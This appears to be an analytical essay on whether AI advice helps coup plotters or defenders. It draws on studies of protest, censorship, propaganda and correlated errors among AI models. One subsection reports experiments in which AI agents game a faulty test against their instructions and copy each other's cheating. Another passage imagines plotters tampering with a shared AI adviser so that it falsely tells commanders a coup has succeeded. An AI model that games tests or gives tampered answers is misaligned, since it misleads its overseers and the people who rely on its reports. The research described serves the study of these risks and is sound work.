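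Everybody notices a blackout, unlike secret surveillance, so defenders can agree beforehand to treat it as a signal. If members of parliament have all promised to go to the chamber whenever the phones stop working, shutting down the phones helps to bring the members together.

False alarms limit this plan. Suppose an accidental blackout happens once every five years and a self-coup with a blackout once every 50. Only one blackout in 11 would accompany a self-coup, and after a few wasted journeys people will stop coming. Requiring a second sign, such as troops outside parliament, would prevent most false alarms. But the plotters may learn the rule and cut off only a few chosen people or delay the second sign. An agreement made in advance also can't cover every situation, and defenders with no way to communicate will struggle to change it.

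### When more information sources help a regime

A government can also leave all channels open but distort what people learn from them. Edmond (2013), in *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change*, adds propaganda to the kind of model that Angeletos and colleagues used. Citizens again have only a rough idea of how many people it would take to overthrow the regime, but now the regime can secretly spend resources to seem stronger than it is.

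The citizens in the model know that the regime has a reason to exaggerate its strength. They could correct for this if every regime exaggerated by the same amount, but a regime that is certain to fall has no use for propaganda, and one that is clearly safe has little need of it. So when a regime looks strong, a citizen can't tell whether it is strong and exaggerating slightly or weaker and exaggerating a lot.

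Edmond finds that if citizens' sources become accurate enough while their number stays the same, the regime becomes harder to overthrow. In a simplified example, an uprising needs 40% of citizens, and each citizen joins if their impression of the required share is below 60%. Propaganda raises everyone's impression by 25 percentage points.

| How much impressions vary (standard deviation) | Share who join without propaganda | Share who join with propaganda | Result with propaganda |
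|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percentage points | 66% | 46% | The regime falls |
| 5 percentage points | Almost 100% | 16% | The regime survives |

When impressions vary widely, many people still underestimate the regime despite the propaganda. When they are precise, the propaganda moves nearly everyone past the point at which they give up. (In the full model, citizens also adjust that point because they expect some exaggeration, and the regime chooses how much to exaggerate.)

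Adding sources has a different effect, because it can make propaganda more expensive as well as giving citizens more information. If a regime must bribe or threaten each newspaper separately, ten newspapers cost about ten times as much as one. Edmond finds that more sources then make the regime easier to overthrow. The exception is a regime with strong economies of scale in controlling information, which can distort a tenth source at little extra cost once it has distorted nine.

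The value of a varied press depends on how independent its parts are. It is expensive to corrupt ten editors with their own owners and reporters, much cheaper to corrupt ten stations with one owner, and perhaps cheapest to corrupt ten thousand AI personas with one operator. AI could also give citizens more independent ways to check a claim, as Rosie did for politicians' expenses in Brazil. But the model gives a reason not to rely on good private advisers alone. If everyone's adviser draws precise conclusions from the same distorted sources, that precision may help the regime.

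### What earlier technologies did for protest

Mobile phones spread across Africa while many countries had almost no landlines, so researchers could see what happens when many people suddenly become able to call each other. *Liberation Technology*, published by Microeconomic Insights, summarises Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei's study of phone coverage and protests across the continent between 1998 and 2012. They compared small areas within the same country. Phones might still have arrived first in places that were already likely to protest, so they also used differences in how often lightning struck, since lightning damages phone equipment and slows the spread of coverage.

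Phones increased protest only during economic downturns. When growth fell by about four percentage points, protests per person rose by 8% to 23% more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none, depending on the measure of protest. Better information and easier coordination each explained about half of the effect. The effect was stronger in non-democratic countries and where the state had captured the traditional media. The phones apparently helped people act on an existing grievance rather than creating a new one.

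In *Social Media and Protest Participation*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) studied Russia's largest social network, VK, during protests against electoral fraud in December 2011. Of the 625 cities in their sample, 133 had a protest on the first weekend after the election. Cities with many VK users differ in other ways from cities with few, so simply comparing them could mislead. The researchers instead used chance differences in how VK first spread. Its founder, Pavel Durov, first opened it to students at his university in St Petersburg, and their friends and relatives at home soon joined. Cities that happened to send more students there while Durov was studying ended up with more VK users, but the numbers they sent several years earlier or later had no such effect.

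A 10% increase in VK users made a protest 4.6 percentage points more likely and raised the number of protesters by 19%. In 2023, the three economists published an online correction of an error in two control variables, and they wrote in a summary of the study that year that the results still hold.

VK increased protests without turning people against the government. Cities with more users gave the ruling party more votes, and in a survey weeks before the election their residents were less willing to say they would protest. The network's effect on protests was stronger in larger cities and appeared only once enough people had joined. Among larger cities, those whose users were more evenly split between VK and Facebook had fewer protests, though people discussed the election fraud on both networks. People on different networks could read the same news but couldn't easily arrange to meet. A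 plotter might therefore gain just by scattering defenders across several channels.

Chinese censors seem to have understood the same point. In a 2013 article in the American Political Science Review, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before the censors could remove them, then checked which had disappeared. Within 85 topic areas, posts that harshly criticised the state and its leaders were no more likely to disappear than other posts. The censors concentrated on posts connected with gatherings and other collective action, including some that supported the government. The researchers later tested this by submitting randomly chosen posts of their own and got a similar result.

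A government that leaves complaints up can learn what people dislike, as long as it can stop those people from meeting about it. Deleting the complaints makes the government look afraid of them.

### The falling success of nonviolent campaigns

Chenoweth reported in a 2020 article in the Journal of Democracy that about 65% of nonviolent revolutionary campaigns succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34% did after 2010. Only about 8% of armed campaigns succeeded after 2010. If new communication tools had given organisers a lasting advantage, we might expect more of their campaigns to have succeeded.

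In the April 2025 talk, Chenoweth also described new research with Sooyeon Kang on campaigns with smaller aims, such as higher wages or civil rights. These campaigns won everything they wanted about as often as before, but governments and other opponents defeated more of them outright, and fewer gained partial concessions. People were using protests, strikes and boycotts more than ever.

In a 2020 article, Chenoweth partly blamed the movements themselves. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7% of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010. Movements also relied too much on street demonstrations, which are easier to organise online than a long strike but put less pressure on a government.

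The 2025 talk put more weight on governments learning from each other. Besides paying their inner circle and training soldiers to distrust protesters, they divide the security forces so that a defection in one part doesn't spread to the others. They give violent work to men in plain clothes, whom nobody can trace to an agency. They also jail selected people on charges such as terrorism, avoiding the public massacres that used to turn whole populations against them. All of this makes it harder to coordinate against them. A series of arrests on different charges, like the gradual appointment of loyal judges, gives people no single event to respond to.

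Chenoweth thinks governments use AI mainly to control information, repress selectively and divide their opponents. That may be right, but the figures aren't enough to tell how much AI contributed to the decline, which began well before modern language models. Many other things also changed in those years. The revolutionary campaigns in the data mostly faced governments that already controlled the courts and army. Defenders in a working democracy usually start from a better position.

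### Whether organisers will get another head start

These studies suggest a pattern in which organisers benefit from a new technology before governments learn to control it. VK is an example, as Durov left the company in 2014, saying that allies of President Putin had taken it over. But the evidence for the whole pattern is weaker than for its parts. The phone study ends in 2012 and the VK results mainly concern one weekend, so neither covers the same technology long enough to show its effect disappearing.

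Research on newer phones doesn't show governments regaining full control either. A study cited in Microeconomic Insights found that 3G networks reduced confidence in governments worldwide and made incumbents less likely to win re-election. Another found that mobile internet increased support for extreme right-wing parties in Europe. Phones can therefore keep weakening incumbents without strengthening people who want to defend a constitution.

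Organisers may not get the early advantage with AI. Participants in the workshop that Chenoweth and colleagues describe said that authoritarian governments and anti-democratic groups were already using AI for surveillance, persuasion and organising, and were benefiting from having started early. Activists were more hesitant, partly for good ethical reasons. Also, phones and social networks spread because ordinary people wanted to talk to each other, whereas an AI system that can read huge numbers of messages is more useful to those who have access to that many.

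Plotters who have more time can also better counter the tools defenders use to organise. Governments took years to adapt to social media, while Yoon's attempt was over in six hours. A president who acts on impulse may face tools that his officials have never tried to counter, but a leader who removes checks gradually has years to buy surveillance systems, test them on minor opponents and learn how people get around them. A new organising tool is therefore most likely to help against a hurried self-coup, which defenders already had a fair chance of stopping.

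## When equal advice favours each side

A group of seven officials needed all its members to stop a plot, so the plotters could break it up by frightening one of them. If any one of the seven could have stopped the plot alone, the plotters would have had to frighten all seven. Which side gains from better advice therefore depends heavily on how many defenders must succeed.

### One success or an unbroken wall

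The economist Jack Hirshleifer described the two extremes in a 1983 article about public goods. In his first example, each landowner on a low-lying island looks after a stretch of sea wall. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so one careless landowner can flood everybody. In his other example, several missile batteries around a city fire at one incoming missile, and the city survives if any of them hits it. Some political defences resemble the sea wall, and others resemble the batteries.

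Suppose five defenders each have an independent 30% chance of doing their part in time. The table shows their chance of stopping the plot, and how it changes if AI advice to both sides lowers each defender's chance to 10% or raises it to 50%.

| Who must succeed | Each has a 10% chance | Each has a 30% chance | Each has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | 83% | 97% |
| Any three of the five | 1% | 16% | 50% |
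| All five | 0.001% | 0.2% | 3% |

Equal advice could raise or lower the figure, because the adviser that helps a judge write a ruling within the hour may also help the plotters find a way around it.

When only one of the five defenders has to succeed, better odds for each defender raise the defence's chance of success by only 14 percentage points, while worse odds lower it by 42. When three must succeed, better odds add 34 points and worse odds take away 15. A country that relies on single vetoes therefore stands to lose more from well-advised plotters than it could gain from well-advised defenders. When all five must succeed, the defence is so weak that advice hardly matters.

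In his case for separated powers, James Madison mostly assumed that one successful defender is enough to stop a plot. In *The Federalist* No. 51, which he wrote in 1788 to win support for the American constitution, he argued that the people running each branch need both the legal means and the personal motives to resist the others. If a usurper needs money from Congress and convictions from the courts, either could obstruct him. Madison added that the states and the federal government would also check each other, which gives a plot more defenders to overcome. In No. 10, he argued that people with dishonest aims trust each other less as the number who have to agree grows, so a plot that needs more accomplices is harder to organise.

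Dividing power among branches of government helps the defenders only while the plotters need something from each branch. A president with enough loyal troops and money can ignore Congress and the courts for a month. To remove that president, the defenders may need a legislature that impeaches, a court that upholds the impeachment and security forces that obey the court. The same constitution then hinders the defenders, because whichever side needs every group to cooperate is at a disadvantage. Plotters who replace their accomplices with machines shift that burden onto the defenders.

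Brazil in 2022 was close to the case where one defender's success is enough, because the plan could hardly work without the army, and the army's commander refused. Parliaments and courts with several judges are in the middle, because they need a majority. Tunisia in 2021 was closest to the case where every defender must succeed, because Saied's opponents needed several institutions to act and one of them, the constitutional court, didn't exist.

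Many real defences mix these types. In Seoul, enough members had to reach the chamber, the soldiers had to hold back and the president had to comply with the vote. If each step has an 80% chance of happening, all three happen 51% of the time. An adviser that guaranteed that enough members arrived would raise this only to 64%, because the soldiers and the president would be as unpredictable as before.

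### When five defenders share an adviser

Five defenders who consult the same AI model may not succeed or fail independently. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the model fails or plotters capture it, and either event would stop all five defenders. If only one defender needs to succeed, their overall chance of success falls from 83% to 58%.

But defenders would not use an adviser that only did harm, so suppose it also raises each defender's chance from 30% to 50% whenever it works. The next table compares one shared adviser with five separate ones, each with its own 30% chance of failing and stopping the defender who relies on it.

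| Who must succeed | No adviser | One shared adviser | Five separate advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 83% | 68% | 88% |
| Any three of the five | 16% | 35% | 24% |
| All five | 0.2% | 2.2% | 0.5% |

When one successful defender is enough to stop the plot, a shared adviser leaves the five defenders worse off than no adviser. It would be worth using only if it failed less than about 14% of the time. Separate advisers are better because the plot succeeds only if all five defenders fail.

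Where three or five defenders must act, sharing one adviser is better, because five separate advisers give the coalition five chances to lose a member. The usual recommendation to use several providers therefore suits judges and commanders who can each block a plot alone much better than it suits a coalition that needs every member, unless the shared adviser is an easy target.

A shared adviser might well be an easy target. Suppose the hundred commanders in the earlier example all ask one adviser whether a coup has succeeded, and plotters have tampered with it so that it answers yes. Each commander gets the same confident reply from a system that has been right about everything else, and those who check with each other find that their answers match. The plotters no longer need a radio station to spread the claim that they have won. Davidson and colleagues point out that an entire AI workforce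 could derive from a few compromised systems, so the plotters might have to tamper only once.

If all the commanders know that the others consult the same adviser, an honest public statement from it would give them common knowledge within seconds. This makes a shared adviser useful to defenders, but also worth capturing.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Buying from several providers protects defenders only if the providers' models fail on different occasions. Davidson and colleagues observe that a few organisations already do all the most advanced AI development, so defenders have few providers to choose from. The available models also make similar mistakes.

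Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 1 would mean the errors always rose and fell together. For human forecasters, it is usually 0.1 to 0.3. If *n* advisers' errors have a correlation of *r*, averaging their answers removes about as much random error as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent advisers.

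Part of that correlation would appear even among faultless advisers. Two forecasters who both give a 60% chance to an event that doesn't happen are both off by 60 points, even if 60% was the right estimate. The human range also comes from a different study, and the models are about two years old. So the 0.77 probably overstates how many flaws the models share.

Spiro's finding that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, is harder to explain away. If every officer asks, "Will this coup succeed?", they may all get an estimate that is too high, and some will join a coup they would otherwise have resisted. An officer who asks whether the coup will fail might instead be given a chance of success that is too low.

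*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of this problem by looking only at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and measuring how often they picked the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better advisers may therefore make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them.

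Models from different companies can make very similar mistakes. One model from Google and another from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. Shared mistakes also limit how much it helps to have one model check another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it passed many wrong answers because it had made the same mistakes.

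Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% got none. Suppose an official sends evidence of a plot to 20 newspapers, each of which uses AI to choose the most promising quarter of its tips. The country needs only one to follow it up, but if one newspaper's model overlooks the tip, the other 19 may well overlook it too.

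### Rule-breaking that spreads between AI agents

AI systems can also pick up bad behaviour from each other while they work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, mostly on programming problems with one faulty automatic test. Correct code failed this test, and an agent could pass it only by using a trick that its instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

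Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Cheating still spread when cheats were rejected. An AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

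The political equivalent would be ministries whose AI systems can read each other's files. If one system carries out an unlawful instruction and the job appears as complete in the file, the others may treat the instruction as permitted. Human officials can get used to small violations in the same way, but more slowly.

Warnings worked much better when they came early. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule before anything had marked the cheat as accepted, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning came after acceptance. Repeating the warning also helped. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents copied a single cheater when nobody warned them, 12 did after one warning, and two did after a second. If ministries' systems behave similarly, a court that condemns an order before any ministry has carried it out will achieve much more than one that rules the next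 day.

The choice of model mattered even more. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than a rival from OpenAI, so a model's brand doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

These tasks are very different from a constitutional crisis. Every problem involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Cheating also stopped when the large networks moved on to a second problem; none of their 3,055 agents cheated on it.

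### Who has more left to gain

Even if the advisers work perfectly, equal advice may help one side more than the other. A united group already knows its goal, its leader and its plan, so AI can do little to unite it further, while a divided group has much more room to improve. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and lists being unable to "come together" to choose goals as one way of losing it. On this view, ten institutions with excellent advisers may have no control over events until something brings them together.

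A simple calculation shows how far the argument holds. A side's strength is the quality of its plan multiplied by the share of its people who carry it out together, and its chance of winning is its share of the two sides' total strength. Both sides begin with plans of quality 0.5, but 90% of the plotters carry out their plan together, compared with 40% of the defenders.

| What AI improves | Plotters' strength | Defenders' strength | Defenders' chance |
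|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.20 | 31% |
| Both sides' plans, to 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 31% |
| Plans, and half of each side's missing unity | 0.76 | 0.56 | 42% |
| The same, but the defenders' plan reaches only 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 36% |

When AI gives both sides better plans, the odds don't change. The defenders gain only when AI also helps them act together, and even then they only match the plotters. To get ahead, they need another advantage, such as greater numbers, which they often have.

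The last row allows for the main objection, that plotters gain more from planning, speed and surprise. They choose the day and can spend months with their adviser on one scenario. The defenders learn of the plan when it begins, and their advisers may then have an hour to work out a response.

Part of this objection has a good answer. Preparing for ten possible plots used to take ten times as much staff work as preparing for one, so most institutions prepared for none. AI reduces that work enough for institutions to do it in advance. An adviser that does a week's legal research in an hour is also more useful to people who have only an hour than to people who have had all year. But the plotters can ask their own adviser which of the ten plots the defenders have prepared for least. Preparation also has to produce agreements between institutions, not just good plans, and defenders find those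 agreements hard to reach.

### An experiment on competing groups that can talk

Timothy Cason, who also ran the divide-and-conquer games, provides laboratory evidence on this question with fellow economists Sheremeta and Zhang. In *Asymmetric and Endogenous Within-Group Communication in Competitive Coordination Games* (2015), they put Purdue students into groups of three, and each group competed against one rival group throughout the 30 rounds.

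In every round, each student decided how much of 60 units of play money to spend on the contest. A group's strength was the smallest amount any member spent, so anything the others spent above that was wasted. A group's chance of winning was its share of the two groups' combined strength, and each member of the winning group received 60 units. Depending on the session, neither group, one group or both groups could chat among themselves for a minute before each round.

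| Who could talk | Spending per person | Wasted | Chance of winning | Net earnings per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 11.2 | 2.9 | 50% | 18.8 |
| One group: those who could talk | 14.0 | 0.4 | 61% | 22.7 |
| One group: their silent rivals | 11.3 | 2.5 | 39% | 12.0 |
| Both groups | 20.1 | 1.3 | 50% | 9.9 |

(The chances of winning follow from the average spending and earnings.)

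Plotters are usually in the position of the group that could talk while its rivals could not. That group wasted almost nothing and won about three rounds in five. One member wrote, "i bet we'd be dumb like them if we couldn't talk". Letting the silent side talk too raised its chance of winning from 39% to 50%. This fits the idea that a divided side has more to gain, and also the calculation in which it catches up but does not get ahead.

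Drawing level was expensive, as both groups spent nearly twice as much when both could talk as when neither could, and earned about half as much. The students used many of their messages to urge each other to compete, and those messages were associated with higher spending. In a real struggle, the equivalent of spending includes arrests and injuries. Defenders of a constitution may accept these harms for a better chance of winning, but better communication on both sides is unlikely to make the struggle milder.

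Neither side is likely to give up the advantage voluntarily. In further sessions, students voted on whether their own group should be able to talk. In the first vote 65 of 72 said yes, and in the second 68 did, although everyone would have earned more if both groups had stayed silent. Political groups will probably feel the same about AI advisers.

The experiment made the two sides more equal than they are in politics. Both groups had three members, both needed every member's effort, and the winners shared the prize equally, so nobody could buy off a member of the other group. Defenders would presumably gain less from talking if they had to win over a colleague favoured by the other side.

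### A single night and a long decline

The number of defenders who must succeed depends on how quickly the takeover happens. A coup that fails on the night is usually over, and the plotters may go to prison. A leader who is gradually removing checks can lose a court case in March and try a slightly different decree in June.

Suppose a plan has three steps, and each has an even chance of failing. If one failure ends the plan, it succeeds about 13% of the time. If the leader can try each step up to three times, each has an 88% chance of eventually working, and the whole plan succeeds 67% of the time. The defenders and their advisers are the same in both cases, but in the second they have to stop the same step three times instead of once.

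Years of decline also give defenders repeated chances, mainly at elections. If each election has a 40% chance of removing the leader, there is a 78% chance that at least one of the next three will. But a leader who uses each term to weaken the press and the courts might reduce the later chances to 25% and 10%, which would lower the overall chance to 60%. Defenders therefore gain more from the same advice if they act early.

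In a December 2025 interview with Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rose Hadshar, who wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* with Davidson and Finnveden, put more weight on gradual change. Hadshar favours better AI tools for making sense of events. Such tools could add up a leader's small steps and show that the twentieth appointment has given one person control of a court. Defenders would still have to agree on when to act.

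### What existing estimates say about this question

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how equal advice would change the chance that a plot succeeds. The closest recent figure covers a broader outcome. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter on 26 November 2026, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%.

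The estimate applies only if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century and AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. It is presented as rough, with wide ranges, and combines gut feelings with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings.

The 23% estimate doesn't show which side equal advice favours, because it doesn't assume that both sides have equal advisers. One of its two largest routes is an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and that autocracy's own defenders had lost long before. Someone who expects AI systems to disobey their owners would also need a different estimate.

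The comparison between routes is more useful than the total. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%. nonplus explains that such a leader has to get past the company's own government, which can see the danger and has the means to stop it. This defence needs only one success. In the other of the two largest routes, a democratic head of government joins forces with a leading AI company. The strongest defender against the company has then joined the plot, and the weaker defenders left have to succeed together.

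Davidson and colleagues think countermeasures could reduce the risk of AI-enabled coups to very low levels if work on them begins immediately. They also think powerful people have good reason to agree to such measures while nobody knows who would benefit from a coup. They admit that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to power, but argue that safeguards may stop the leader from ever seeing a clear opportunity.

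### What would reverse the plotters' advantage

If five defenders act independently, an even chance of stopping a plot requires each to have a 13% chance of success when one success is enough, 50% when three are needed and 87% when all five are needed. Few advisers could raise a defender's chance from 30% to 87%, but 30% would be more than enough if the law let any one of the five block the plot. For example, an emergency decree could lapse unless parliament renews it, or a large payment could require signatures from two officials whom the president can't dismiss.

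Such vetoes work only if the plotters still need the people who hold them. A treasury official can't stop a president whose AI systems can move the money without the official's signature. The official also needs legal protection, or they may be too afraid to use the veto. And the plotters must lose something when they fail, because otherwise they can keep trying and the vetoes have to stop them every time.

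When no single defender can block a plot, the defenders need a public trigger agreed on beforehand and a way to see each other respond to it. Defenders whom the plotters favour must also expect to lose more under the plotters' rule than the plotters are paying them. AI can help with all of this, but mostly before the crisis, and only if the plotters can't capture the coalition's shared system. Officials who can each stop a plot alone should get their advice from separate sources rather than rely on that system.

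Where these conditions hold, equal advice would favour the defenders, partly because an accurate adviser would tell the plotters, before they began, how likely joint resistance was. A ruler who expects such resistance does better to respect everyone's rights.
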